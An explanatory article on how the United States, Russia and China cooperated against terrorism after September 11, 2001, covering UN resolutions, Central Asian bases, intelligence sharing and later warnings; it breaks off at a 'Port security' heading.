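# Post-9/11 counterterrorism cooperation among the United States, Russia and China

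## The three powers and the attacks of September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen men from al-Qaeda, an Islamist militant network led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. The next day the United States, Russia and China voted together at the United Nations to condemn the attacks, and within months American and Russian leaders were calling terrorism a common enemy. Russia and China each gave the United States some help against terrorism, but less than leaders had promised in their speeches. The improvement that terrorism had brought to American-Russian relations was over by February 2007, when Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, denounced American conduct abroad in a speech in Munich.

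Al-Qaeda was a non-state actor that operated across borders, but it had a government's protection. RFE/RL notes that the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan, shielded bin Laden. Russia was backing the Northern Alliance, a coalition of Afghan forces under the commander Ahmad Shah Massoud, which HistoryNet describes as the last faction opposing the Taliban.

### Relations before the attacks

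When George W. Bush took office in January 2001, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told him that the top three concerns for American security were terrorism, weapons proliferation and China, according to *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation*, a report for the US Congress by Kan (2010). In April an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. The collision and Washington's approval of arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing claims, strained relations between the two countries.

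China also said it faced a militant threat at home, in the northwestern region of Xinjiang. Xinjiang is the home of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, and it had seen repeated unrest since 1990. Beijing blamed Uighur separatists for attacks there in the 1990s, while Uighurs described executions, torture and religious persecution. Some Uighur activists had reportedly trained in Afghanistan. Kan lists concern about attacks at home among China's motives for supporting the campaign against terrorism.

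Russia's case was bloodier. The country had already fought one war against separatists in Chechnya, a republic on its southern edge, which ended in stalemate. In 1999 explosions in apartment blocks killed about 300 people. According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, Russian officials blamed separatists linked to the fighting in Chechnya. The army then went back into Chechnya. Two months into that second invasion Putin, then prime minister, defended it to Americans in a New York Times article, whose warning the political scientist Remington calls "remarkably prescient". Western governments were not persuaded at the time and condemned the war as a campaign against separatists.

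Putin had been calling for a joint front against terrorism since he became president in January 2000. Hill points out in *Extremists and Bandits* that he was among the first leaders to raise the alarm about training camps in Afghanistan, and that Moscow joined Washington in supporting United Nations sanctions against the Taliban in December 2000. The two governments were already cooperating to a limited extent nine months before the attacks.

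Bush and Putin first met on June 16, 2001, at an estate in Slovenia. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that sued for the transcripts of their conversations, published the record of this meeting in December 2025. Bush told Putin that he saw Russia as part of the West and not as an enemy, then asked about press freedom and the fighting in Chechnya. Putin deflected the press question and preferred to talk about terrorism. He also raised the idea of Russia joining NATO, the American-led military alliance, and complained that Russia felt "left out". The two also discussed NATO's expansion and the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting defenses against ballistic missiles, both of which became sources of quarrels in later years.

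The mood was still good. Bush told reporters afterwards that he had got "a sense of his soul". On July 6 Putin telephoned to wish him a happy birthday, and Bush, according to Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026), suggested that Putin call him George. Some of the friendliness that people now credit to September 11 was therefore already there in July.

### The first weeks

On September 9 two al-Qaeda men posing as journalists killed Massoud with a bomb. Putin called Bush the same day. According to Brookings' *The impact of September 11 on US-Russian relations*, he warned of "a foreboding that something was about to happen, something long in preparation".

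Putin later told the press that he had warned the Americans about bin Laden, which annoyed the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. In *Putin's Statement*, a memo of September 25, Rumsfeld (2001) allowed that Putin might have raised the subject but wrote that, to his knowledge, Washington had no warning of what bin Laden would do. The two versions are compatible, because a general warning with no target or date would not have revealed bin Laden's plans. The eight transcripts that the National Security Archive released in January 2026 include none between July 6 and September 12, so they do not settle how Putin worded any warning.

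The National Security Archive's *The Bush-Putin Transcripts* (2026) repeats the usual statement that Putin was the first foreign leader to call Bush on the day of the attacks. Putin did call that day, but RFE/RL's *Security Watch* (2001), written the same week, reports that he spoke to Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, and sent Bush a telegram. The presidents spoke the next morning, for five minutes. In the White House's *Telcon with Russian President Putin* (2001), Bush thanks Putin: "You were the first leader to call yesterday." Putin said that he had ordered a minute of silence across Russia and that the two countries must "become closer together".

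In *Russia's Tattered 9/11 Promise*, Dougherty recalls from her time reporting in Moscow that Putin went beyond sympathy early on by calling off a military exercise that simulated a conflict with the United States. American forces were on high alert, so the cancellation removed a real chance of misunderstanding. Bush later said it had shown him that Putin understood the Cold War was over.

China's president, Jiang Zemin, also sent condolences on September 11, and on the 12th he reportedly promised Bush by telephone to cooperate against terrorism. On September 18, he set conditions in a call with the British prime minister, Tony Blair. Jiang said that a war on terrorism needed conclusive evidence and specific targets, to spare innocent people, and that it had to comply with the United Nations Charter and give the Security Council a role. Two days later Beijing announced "unconditional support".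 Kan compares these statements and plausibly suggests that Chinese leaders wavered because they wanted terrorists suppressed but did not want American forces fighting near China's borders, where they already feared "encirclement".

### What the Security Council required

The United States, Russia and China are three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each can veto resolutions. In September 2001, all three voted for two resolutions responding to the attacks.

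The Council adopted Resolution 1368 on September 12 in a 42-minute meeting. Members broke with tradition by standing to vote. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, called the attacks a "brazen challenge to all of humankind", and his Chinese colleague, Wang Yingfan, called them a challenge to the whole international community, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns, 'in Strongest Terms', Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001). Each also raised a concern of his own government. Lavrov said that the attacks underlined how timely the fight against terrorism was and that Russia knew terrorism very well. Wang wanted the Council to have a strong role.

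In the resolution, the Council condemned the attacks as a threat to international peace, called on states to help bring those responsible to justice, and said it would hold anyone who harbored them accountable. It also recognized the right of self-defense, which mattered because a state defending itself under the Charter does not need the Council's permission first. China voted for the resolution six days before Jiang asked Blair for the Council to have a role.

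Resolution 1373, of September 28, was a different kind of document. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the Charter, which lets it bind every member state, and it used the word "decides" where Resolution 1368 had only "calls on". The full text, in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), obliges all states to:

- make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, and freeze the assets of people who commit them;
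- deny safe haven to terrorists and their backers, and stop them from using national territory against other countries;
- bring terrorists to justice, and help other states with criminal investigations;
- control borders and identity papers so that terrorists cannot move freely.

The Council used weaker wording on exchanging operational intelligence, only calling on states to find ways to do more of it. It also set up a committee of its own members to monitor the results, and asked every state to report to the committee within 90 days on the steps it had taken.

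The resolution contains no definition of terrorism. The meeting that adopted it began at 10:50 p.m. and ended at 10:53.

### The common-enemy hypothesis

On the night of September 11, Bush told his National Security Council that the attacks were a "great opportunity" to engage Russia and China. His remark reflects the common-enemy hypothesis, the idea that a shared danger leads rival states to restrain their rivalry and cooperate.

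For a year or so it was close to official doctrine. In November 2001, with Putin beside him at the White House, Bush said that terrorism made close cooperation on all issues "even more urgent", in the transcript kept by the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Vladimir Putin of Russia* (2001). A joint statement that month declared that neither country regarded the other as an enemy or threat, a line quoted in The Moscow Times' *Opportunities Presented by 9/11 Lost 13 Years On*. The plainest version came in the State of the Union speech of January 29, 2002. Bush (2002), in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, told Americans that "a common danger is erasing old rivalries" and named Russia, China and India as partners. (In the same speech he promised to deploy missile defenses, which Moscow had opposed for years.)

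The White House's National Security Strategy of 2002 described the great powers as "on the same side", united by the dangers of "terrorist violence and chaos". It also described them as "increasingly united by common values", with Russia moving toward democracy and China discovering economic freedom. These were separate reasons to expect cooperation, and if cooperation had lasted, it would have been hard to tell which was responsible.

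Moscow compared the new partnership to the anti-Hitler coalition of the Second World War. The precedent is mixed, because that alliance was exceptionally close but broke up soon after the enemy surrendered.

Some officials doubted the hypothesis from the start. Eight days after the State of the Union, Tenet told Congress that the attacks had not changed "the fundamentals" of China's approach to the United States. Beijing's defense white paper of December 2002 said that countries had been cooperating more since the attacks but that the major powers were still competing.

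### How deep is a unanimous vote?

Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of cooperation that does not depend on friendly statements. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) provide a good one in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They disagreed with scholars who had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties, even without punishment for breaking them, and who concluded that punishment hardly matters.

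Their reply uses the example of a school board member who cuts music budgets. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and in a district that made no cuts. She hears about as many mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces. States choose their treaties in much the same way, so a record of compliance may only show that they promised what they were going to do anyway.

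Downs and colleagues therefore ask about the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement requires states "to depart from what they would have done in its absence". Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, so they suggest estimating it from the situation when states signed, or from the trend before. They admit that the measure is crude. Even a good agreement will look shallow if states had little to gain from cooperating.

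Deep agreements are hard to reach because they need much stronger enforcement than shallow ones. In a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 percent, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal as the agreed cuts get larger. A cut of 5 percent holds if the victim of cheating retaliates for two periods. But if next period's gains are worth 95 percent of this period's, even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

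In Resolution 1373, the UN Security Council called on states to join the 1999 international convention against the financing of terrorism. RFE/RL reported that Putin's press secretary said on September 13, two weeks before the vote, that Putin had told his justice minister he wanted the convention's provisions in Russian law. The attacks may well have influenced Putin, but on this point the resolution called for nothing beyond what he already wanted.

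Much of the rest of the resolution required just as little of Moscow and Beijing. Both were already pursuing the people they called terrorists, and because the text did not define terrorism, each could go on deciding who those people were. Each government wrote its own report to a committee on which both powers sat, and the resolution specified no penalty for poor compliance. It could still demand a lot of a country with no law on terrorist finance. But the Russian and Chinese votes for it are weak evidence that a common enemy had changed how either behaved toward the United States. Putin's acceptance of American troops at bases in former Soviet Central Asia is much stronger evidence of such a change.

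There are four main explanations for why the cooperation stayed shallow and the goodwill between Washington and Moscow faded. The first is that the three governments never faced the same enemy, because each meant different people by the word "terrorist" and helped only against those who threatened it. The second is that Putin expected recognition and restraint in return for his help, and Washington broke this bargain by ending the ABM Treaty and enlarging NATO. A rival explanation is that the break came between 2003 and 2005, when mass protests brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, and the Russian and Chinese leaderships came to fear American support for such movements more than they feared al-Qaeda. The fourth is that terrorists could kill thousands of people but could not threaten the survival of a great power, so the danger was too small to outweigh the rivalry.

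## What the United States and Russia did together

Putin announced how he would help the United States 13 days after the September 11 attacks. On September 22, 2001, he talked with Bush for about an hour and met with Russia's top military, foreign policy and intelligence officials for seven hours, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Offers Limited Assistance to U.S.-Led Antiterrorism Coalition* (2001). The next day he consulted the presidents of the five former Soviet republics in Central Asia. On the evening of September 24, Russian television interrupted its programs to broadcast his decision.

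Russian President Vladimir Putin offered intelligence on terrorist camps, Russian airspace for planes carrying humanitarian aid, more weapons for the Northern Alliance and help with search and rescue. He did not offer combat troops. He said Russia's allies in Central Asia agreed with this position, and that deeper cooperation was possible depending on how good Russia's relations were with the countries that wanted it.

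Two analysts whom Wesolowsky (2001) interviewed for RFE/RL the next day interpreted the speech in opposite ways. Pavel Felgenhauer, a Russian military analyst, thought it was a setback for Washington. He reasoned that allowing humanitarian flights meant ruling out military ones, and that if the Central Asian governments had agreed to this, American forces could not use the region. Oksana Antonenko, of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, thought the speech gave Uzbekistan a "green light" to accept a limited American deployment. Antonenko was right, and the United States soon had bases in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan.

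### The bases in Central Asia

The bases were the most important thing Russia agreed to, though Putin had first tried to prevent them. Before the speech, his defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, had ruled out Western forces in Central Asia even as a hypothetical. Angela Stent, an American scholar of Russian foreign policy, writes in her Brookings analysis that Putin tried to talk the region's leaders out of accepting the Americans and changed course when he realized he could not stop them. Time reported in September 2001 that the pressure had worked for a while, leading the Tajik and Uzbek leaders to withdraw their offer of facilities to Washington.

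Nixey (2021), in *Russia and 9/11*, doubts that access to the Central Asian bases was Putin's to grant. This doubt has some basis. The Jamestown Foundation noted at the time that some Central Asian leaders were inclined to work with Washington whatever Moscow thought, and Kazakhstan's president offered his country's bases and airspace on the day of Putin's speech. But if Time's account is correct, Putin could at least have delayed the Americans, who went to war in Afghanistan two weeks after he spoke. By cooperating, he gave up the chance to obstruct them when it would have hurt them most.

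In *The Global War on Chechnya*, Kolbe (2021), a former CIA officer, calls Russia's acquiescence critical to the early war. This praise is more credible because he is dismissive of most of what Russia contributed. By way of Central Asia, a C-130 transport plane could fly from Ramstein, in Germany, to Bagram, near Kabul, in 13 hours. Without that route, the trip took two or three days and required several refueling stops and permission from several governments.

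Putin took a political risk at home by cooperating with the United States in Central Asia. Russia's commanders, led by General Staff chief Anatoly Kvashnin, were especially reluctant to work with Americans there. According to Beebe's *Russia's Impact on US National Interests* (2021), Putin went against the advice of nearly all his senior advisers. He also expected a benefit. In November 2001 he said publicly that American influence in Central Asia concerned him less than the camps in northern Afghanistan that had been sending guerrillas to the Caucasus (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2001). The American campaign cleared the north within weeks, which Russia had not managed in years of arming the Taliban's opponents.

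Even with that benefit, Moscow would probably not have accepted American bases there if the attacks had not happened. Putin reversed a known Russian policy, which makes the bases the deepest item of cooperation on the Russian side by the measure of Downs and colleagues. The following spring, *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2002) pledged "transparency and cooperation" in the two countries' dealings with the Central Asian states. The arrangement ended when, under Russian pressure, Uzbekistan expelled the Americans in 2005 and Kyrgyzstan withdrew its permission in 2014.

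Permission to fly over Russia itself was a much smaller concession. The offer of September 24 covered only aid flights, which required almost nothing of Moscow and would have been awkward to refuse. The American military needed to fly over Central Asia, and Russia acquiesced to those flights along with the bases there.

### Weapons for the Northern Alliance

Putin's offer of weapons continued Russia's existing support for the Northern Alliance. Felgenhauer thought the offer was empty because the Alliance was already getting as many Russian arms as it could absorb. Antonenko thought Moscow might now stop charging for the arms and might send something better than outdated equipment from its own forces.

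By November 2001, the United States was paying for arms for the Northern Alliance. Putin met Bush and his officials in the Cabinet Room on November 13 and, according to the White House's *Expanded Meeting with Vladimir Putin President of the Russian Federation* (2001), thanked him for the financing. He complained that American buyers had first tried to get Russian arms from Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and asked how anyone could buy from the Kyrgyz, whose soldiers wore sneakers. When Bush wondered aloud which budget the money was coming from, Putin said it made no difference.

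Russia continued to arm the Northern Alliance, which it had supported before the attacks, but the United States now paid for the weapons. This was a bigger change for Washington than for Moscow, though Washington did it to gain a ground force for its own war in Afghanistan.

Putin's influence over the Northern Alliance was potentially more useful than the arms Russia supplied. He told Bush that the Alliance's leaders had promised him, at a meeting in Dushanbe, the Tajik capital, not to capture Kabul until there was a decision on a new Afghan government. They had just moved into Kabul anyway, saying that the Taliban had already left. Putin said that Moscow would now tell them to be moderate or lose their arms supply. Washington could not have made that threat as credibly, but the Alliance's leaders had already broken their promise to Putin about Kabul.

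At the same meeting, Putin offered to send Russian special forces into Afghanistan to rescue downed air crews, but said he would not discuss the offer in public. The forces had helicopters and experience in Chechnya, and were in Dushanbe, where they had trained with Americans. Putin had mentioned search and rescue in his September speech, but Ivanov had said the next day that Russia would take no part in military action in Afghanistan. Sending Russian soldiers back into a country that the Soviet army had left in 1989 would have been a major change. The memorandum records the offer but does not establish that any such mission took place.

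### Intelligence on Afghanistan

In the most concrete account, Stent writes that the intelligence Russia shared in the autumn of 2001 covered Afghanistan's topography and caves and helped American forces find their way around Kabul. American officials agreed that it had contributed to the rout of the Taliban.

Russia gave up little by sharing intelligence, and Putin was open about that. According to the White House's *Meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin* (2001), he said in Shanghai on October 21 that he had told his own services, "smashing the Taliban is in our interests, so give them everything we have". Russia had shared intelligence with Washington before, during the Gulf War of 1991. It had also stepped up its appeals for joint action against bin Laden from 1998, when Putin became head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Beebe writes that those appeals failed because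 American officials suspected Moscow of exaggerating the links between Chechens and al-Qaeda, and because Washington at the time preferred to capture and prosecute bin Laden rather than kill him.

Russia would therefore probably have shared much of this material whenever the United States decided to fight the Taliban. The attacks mainly made the United States more willing to use it.

In Shanghai, Putin complained to Bush that Russia was getting little information in return for what it shared. Some time after the Russians began sharing, he said, American experts told them that US law prohibited giving Russia certain information. "That is an excuse," Bush answered. "We must stop this." Putin repeated that the Americans said there was a law. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, acknowledged that the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, might still have some problems, and Bush remarked that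 the ice of the Cold War was still thawing. Later in the conversation, Bush told Putin that he needed to know if Russia was providing information and not receiving any.

Bush tried to share intelligence with Russia. In November he promised to tell Putin immediately if American intelligence learned of a threat in Russia. The same month, the two men attended a special session of the president's daily intelligence briefing at Bush's ranch in Texas.

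American and Russian officials were also setting up regular cooperation. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, was due in Moscow on September 19, 2001, for talks that included a joint working group on Afghanistan, according to *September-December 2001*, a chronology of the American response. In their statement of May 24, 2002, the presidents widened the group's agenda, renamed it the Working Group on Counterterrorism, and welcomed a new treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases. According to Kolbe, the two countries also let each other question detainees, and these exchanges led to some arrests.

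This cooperation did not turn the two countries' intelligence services into partners. Tenet, the CIA director at the time, wrote in his memoir, "In the final analysis, it was still a game of spy versus spy." Lukyanov (2011), the editor of a foreign policy journal in Moscow, quotes this line in *The opportunity that wasn't* to support his argument that the attacks never gave the two countries a real chance of friendship.

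### The NATO-Russia Council and the Pankisi Gorge

Bush told the Russian delegation in November 2001 that he wanted Russia to have "a unique role with NATO". In a telephone call on April 2, 2002, summarized by Meduza, Putin asked Bush to stay in Europe an extra day that May and stop in Rome so they could sign the documents for a NATO-Russia Council, a forum for political and military coordination. Putin wanted the council in place before November, when NATO planned to begin accession talks with several former Eastern Bloc countries, including the Baltic states. He said it would "reduce the tension and pressure in my country". Bush went to Rome, and the leaders signed the documents.

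Washington gave up little by agreeing to the NATO-Russia Council, since NATO went ahead with its enlargement. The council gave Putin something to show a Russian public that disliked the enlargement. Putin had wanted Russia to be included even before the September 11 attacks, and had raised the idea of joining NATO with Bush in Slovenia. The attacks probably had a lot to do with Bush's eagerness to include Russia.

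Work with NATO led to some useful, unglamorous counterterrorism projects. By 2013, Russia and Europe had common airspace alerts, and Russia and NATO were supplying the Afghan security services with Russian helicopters (Vaino, 2013, *Can Russia and the West Cooperate More Closely on Counterterrorism?*). People on both sides considered the programs too valuable to cut off. Vaino expected them to survive the ups and downs of relations between governments, but the forecast held up poorly. Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, and Congress then prohibited cooperation between the American and Russian militaries.

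The other new effort of 2002 concerned the Pankisi Gorge, a valley in Georgia where Chechen fighters had taken refuge. Putin had brought maps of Georgia to the Shanghai meeting. He complained that Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, had put 500 to 700 guerrillas on trucks and moved them across the country to attack Abkhazia, a breakaway region. Putin said Shevardnadze was now too weak to deal with such people and had not paid his army in eight months.

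At a summit in Canada on June 27, 2002, Bush treated the problem as shared. "We have an obligation to help you fight them off," he told Putin, according to the transcript Meduza quotes. He suggested that the two governments write a plan together and tell the Georgians what to do. If Shevardnadze could not manage it, they would try "something else". Putin replied, "We will not go to their territory," which sounds like a promise to keep Russian troops out of Georgia.

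In the transcript, the two presidents only agree to make a plan, but it could have led to deep cooperation. The American president was proposing to work with Russia against militants whose main enemy was Russia, in a third country whose sovereignty both presidents had promised to uphold a month earlier. Putin, in turn, seemed to be forgoing the use of force on his own border. Their governments did not trust each other enough to achieve much with the plan. Kolbe reports that Moscow came to believe the United States was funding, training and equipping the Chechens in the gorge.

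### Nuclear material

The United States and Russia could help each other against nuclear terrorism more than any other country could, because together they hold more than 95 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2007), citing Tenet's memoir, reported that Bush briefed Putin shortly after the attacks on Umma Tameer-e-Nau, a Pakistani group that included nuclear scientists and was helping the Taliban and al-Qaeda to develop nuclear arms. Bush then asked "point blank" whether Russia could account for all of its own nuclear material. Putin gave a confident but carefully worded answer, which the newspaper reported as an admission that he could not account for every weapon.

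In 2006, the United States and Russia entered a formal arrangement as co-chairs of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. Nearly 90 states had joined by 2021. Beebe considers the initiative a useful platform for detecting, preventing and responding to nuclear threats.

Both governments had their own reasons to keep nuclear bombs away from terrorists. They were also working together to secure nuclear material more generally, and the attacks gave that work a new purpose and more energy. The initiative began a year before Putin's speech in Munich, when the friendship was nearly over, so nuclear cooperation evidently did not depend on the friendship. But when relations became much worse after 2014, the two governments cut back their work on securing nuclear material.

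### The supply route through Russia

Nixey calls the Northern Distribution Network, a route for supplying American forces in Afghanistan, Russia's "most practical contribution" to the common cause. It took almost a decade to set up. By then Putin had given his Munich speech and Russia had fought a war with Georgia, so post-September 11 solidarity does not explain it well.

Moscow wanted the Americans to go on fighting the Taliban. As late as 2021, according to Stent, Russia would have preferred a small American force to stay in Afghanistan and hold off the terrorists. The supply route also left the American military dependent on Russian goodwill, and Nixey writes that the route had the usual problems of such dependence. Russia was helping with a war that served its interests, on terms that gave it some leverage. The help was still real, and it required some arrangement between the two governments.

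As American forces were leaving Afghanistan in June 2021, Putin told President Joe Biden that he would object to any new American military presence in Central Asia. That autumn the two countries' top generals reportedly discussed an alternative, in which the United States would fly counterterrorism missions over Afghanistan from Russian bases in the region. Kolbe thought Moscow would demand to know too much about the missions for the idea to work.

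### Warnings, 2011 to 2019

The longest-lasting form of cooperation was also the simplest, with one government telling the other when it learned of a possible attack. This practice is older than the war on terrorism. In 1983, during a very tense period of the Cold War, the CIA and the Soviet KGB opened a secret channel called Gavrilov to discuss sensitive security threats, including terrorism. Officials on both sides later described it as helpful, even though the two services were then on opposite sides of a war in Afghanistan. Warnings passed between Moscow and Washington after 2001 are therefore weak evidence of a new kind of cooperation.

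In 2011 the FSB told the FBI and the CIA that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a young man living in the United States, had been associating with militant Islamists in Russia's North Caucasus. The FBI investigated, found no links to terrorism and closed the case. In April 2013 Tsarnaev and his brother set off bombs at the Boston Marathon that killed three people. The two governments still dispute whether the Americans failed to follow up or the Russians told them too little. Russia had its own reasons to ask about Tsarnaev and would probably have done so without any partnership. But the information could have saved lives in Boston if the FBI had made better use of it.

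Russia also sometimes got little help from the United States. Code and Dagger's *Ex-Spies* describes an FBI cable, also from 2011, about Russian requests for information on Doku Umarov, the leader of a Chechen Islamist movement. The FBI replied that it had no file on Umarov, even though the United States had put him on its terrorism list.

The best-documented success came in December 2017, when the CIA gave Russia intelligence about a cell of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria. The cell's members were planning to bomb the Kazan Cathedral in St. Petersburg, and Russia arrested them. Putin telephoned President Donald Trump to thank him. RAND's *Russia Is Not a Viable Counterterrorism Partner for the United States* (2018) quotes James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, describing the call as a "rather theatric gesture" about something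 that happened regularly out of public view. In 2019 Russia thanked the United States again, for information about another planned attack on Russian soil.

These tips were valuable to Russia, but the Americans would have passed them on to almost anyone, because US intelligence agencies have a legal "duty to warn" people they know to be in danger.

### Was Russian intelligence of any use?

Condoleezza Rice called Russia "one of our best allies in terms of intelligence sharing". Kolbe said 20 years later that this "was just not true". He said that Britain, France, Israel, Jordan, Morocco, Egypt and even Libya, among others, shared orders of magnitude more with the United States after September 11 than Russia did.

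His explanation is that neither side had good sources on what the other most wanted to know. The Russians could not help find bin Laden, and the Americans could not help in Chechnya. The two sides also handled intelligence differently. American agencies sent volumes of finished analysis, which the Russians considered generally worthless because they wanted leads they could use to capture or kill particular enemies. The Americans received little on their own targets and a great deal on Chechens, and began to suspect that Moscow's reports were meant to influence rather than inform them.

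Other CIA veterans, John Sipher, Steven Hall, Douglas Wise and Marc Polymeropoulos, went further in a July 2020 Washington Post article, which Code and Dagger summarizes. They accused Russian intelligence of using the cooperation to identify CIA officers and of giving their names to hostile countries, but offered no specifics. Code and Dagger points out that they also left out the Tsarnaev warning, which is awkward for their argument that Russia can never be trusted to cooperate in good faith.

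A later attempt, in 2018, went no better. Mike Pompeo, then director of the CIA, received the heads of Russia's three main intelligence services at CIA headquarters, and afterwards sent analysts to Moscow to discuss the Islamic State. Douglas London, then the agency's counterterrorism chief for South and Southwest Asia, writes in *What happened when CIA tried to work with the Russians* that the analysts came from his office. The CIA has not allowed him to describe what the Russians provided. He says only that it was consistent with the four officers' verdict that Moscow "never provided meaningful intelligence or information", or worse. By his account, agency officials understood that Pompeo was trying to please Trump.

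Beebe is the most useful source on the other side because he once directed the CIA's analysis of Russia. He thinks Russia made a significant contribution after September 11 and has shown a strong ability to help prevent attacks on Americans. He admits that the evidence is lopsided, because the public nearly always hears about counterterrorism failures while successes tend to stay secret. Beebe, Rice and the critics are all asking readers to trust their judgment of files they cannot publish, and Rice, as a serving official, also had a diplomatic reason to flatter Moscow.

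The accounts differ more on how useful Russian intelligence was overall than on when it was useful. Kolbe writes that Russian sharing "declined precipitously" after the fall of Kabul. According to Beebe, once the Taliban were defeated, American officials began to question the quality of what Russia provided on anything beyond Afghanistan. Stent's account of the maps and caves concerns the same few months in 2001. Russian intelligence most likely helped with one campaign, in a country Moscow knew well, and was of little use after that campaign succeeded, apart from the occasional warning.

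This fits Stent's general view that Moscow and Washington have worked together best when they had "a clear, limited goal involving similar interests", as they did against Nazi Germany and the Taliban. The record supports this view, but the claim is modest, since cooperation between states that already want the same thing is usually shallow, with the bases as the main exception.

### The Crocus City Hall warning and what remains

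On March 7, 2024, two years into Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, the American embassy in Moscow publicly warned of an imminent extremist attack. American officials had already warned the Russian government privately. On March 19 Putin dismissed the warnings as "blackmail". Three days later four gunmen from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow, and set it on fire, killing 143 people.

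London calls the American information credible but limited, and says Putin suspected Washington of withholding detail to embarrass him. Michael DiCianna, writing for CEPA, a Washington research center, cites a Washington Post report that the private warning named Crocus City Hall as a possible target. If so, Putin had little reason to complain that the warning was vague. The shooting lasted 18 minutes, and by DiCianna's timeline no special police unit had reached the hall 68 minutes after the shooting began. FSB director Alexander Bortnikov then accused the United States, Britain and Ukraine of helping the attackers.

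DiCianna concludes that the United States should end counterterrorism cooperation with Russia because warnings put intelligence sources at risk and bring nothing in return. His claim that Russia gave practically no support for most of the war in Afghanistan overlooks the supply route. London, who trusts the FSB no more than DiCianna does, would continue to warn even adversaries. Besides legal and ethical reasons, he argues that a successful attack anywhere brings a terrorist group money and recruits that it can use against Americans.

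By 2024, such warnings were most of the cooperation that remained. The presidents' promises of joint planning had lapsed, the bases had closed, and neither government still treated counterterrorism as a way to improve relations. The United States also gave such warnings to countries that were not its partners. A few months earlier, American intelligence had warned Iran about an ISIS-K attack in the city of Kerman, although the two countries have had no diplomatic relations since 1980. Iran failed to prevent the bombing, which killed 95 people.

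## What the United States and China did together

China helped less than Russia from the start. Its help consisted mainly of meetings, police work, controls on money and cargo, and aid to Afghanistan, and none of it matched Putin's acceptance of American bases in Central Asia. Kan's reports for Congress cover each item separately, so readers can consider whether Beijing would have done it anyway.

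### Talks and terrorist finance

A delegation of Chinese intelligence and police experts arrived in Washington on September 25, 2001, according to VOA's *China, US Strengthen Anti-Terrorism Cooperation* (2001). In December, Francis Taylor, the State Department's coordinator for counterterrorism, went to Beijing with officials from the Pentagon and the Treasury for a second round of talks. The two governments agreed to consult on terrorism twice a year and to set up a working group on terrorist finance.

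The consultations soon fell behind schedule. A joint press release in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S., China Cite Progress in Counterterrorism Campaign* (2004) calls the June 2004 meeting the fourth. On a schedule of two a year from December 2001, it would have been the sixth. Talks also demand little of a government. But these talks were new, and they began only five months after the plane collision, when American officials could not reach senior Chinese officials by telephone.

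The finance group had more substance. At its first meeting, in late May 2002, Chinese officials spent three days in the United States visiting the FBI and Treasury offices that traced terrorist money (Glaser, *Fleshing out the Candid, Cooperative, and Constructive Relationship*, 2002). By the following spring, China had prompted its financial institutions to search for terrorist assets and freeze them (Office of the Coordinator for Counterterrorism, *Patterns of Global Terrorism 2002*, 2003). China also treated people and groups on the US terrorism list the same way as those on the United Nations list.

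That last step went beyond China's obligations, because UN members must freeze the assets of people the UN lists, but nothing required Beijing to accept an American judgment about who was a terrorist. Beijing had a reason to welcome the American list, which from August 2002 included ETIM, a Uighur militant group that China blamed for attacks in Xinjiang. The State Department gave no figure for the money frozen and reported only "some progress", so the practical burden on China may have been close to zero.

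### The FBI office in Beijing

Washington had wanted an FBI office at its Beijing embassy for many years, as Zagaris (2002) notes in *U.S. and P.R.C. Strengthen Enforcement Cooperation and FBI Opens Beijing Office*. In December 2001 China promised Taylor "positive consideration". It gave its approval in February 2002, the month Bush visited Beijing, and the FBI's attaché arrived in September. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, announced the opening on October 24, the day before Jiang Zemin visited Bush's ranch in Texas. (Robert Mueller, the FBI director, traveled to Beijing to open the office "permanently" in April 2004, according to the U.S. Department of State's *FBI Director Looks Forward to Building Strong Ties with Beijing* (2004).)

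Allowing the FBI to open an office in Beijing was probably China's deepest form of cooperation. Beijing had withheld permission for years but granted it within five months of the September 11 attacks, a change that is hard to explain without them. The office also dealt with money laundering and human trafficking, so it was useful to the United States for more than counterterrorism.

The best-documented success in a terrorism case was modest. Chinese police supplied hotel records and other information that helped win guilty pleas from the "Portland Six", defendants in a 2003 American case. In its report on 2005, which the USC U.S.-China Institute reproduces in part, the State Department called this help "instrumental" but added that China's responsiveness to requests "still needs improvement". Three years later, the department was still asking for more depth and responsiveness.

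American officials also disagreed about the intelligence that China shared. James Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, said in December 2002 that the two countries were exchanging information on terrorism "to an unprecedented extent". Eight months earlier, the American commanders responsible for Afghanistan and the Pacific separately said that China's intelligence was not specific enough, particularly compared with what the Philippines, Singapore and Malaysia provided. Both statements can be true if the two governments had shared very little before. But the commanders' assessment probably deserves more weight, because they would have used the information and Kelly had a policy to defend.

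### Port security

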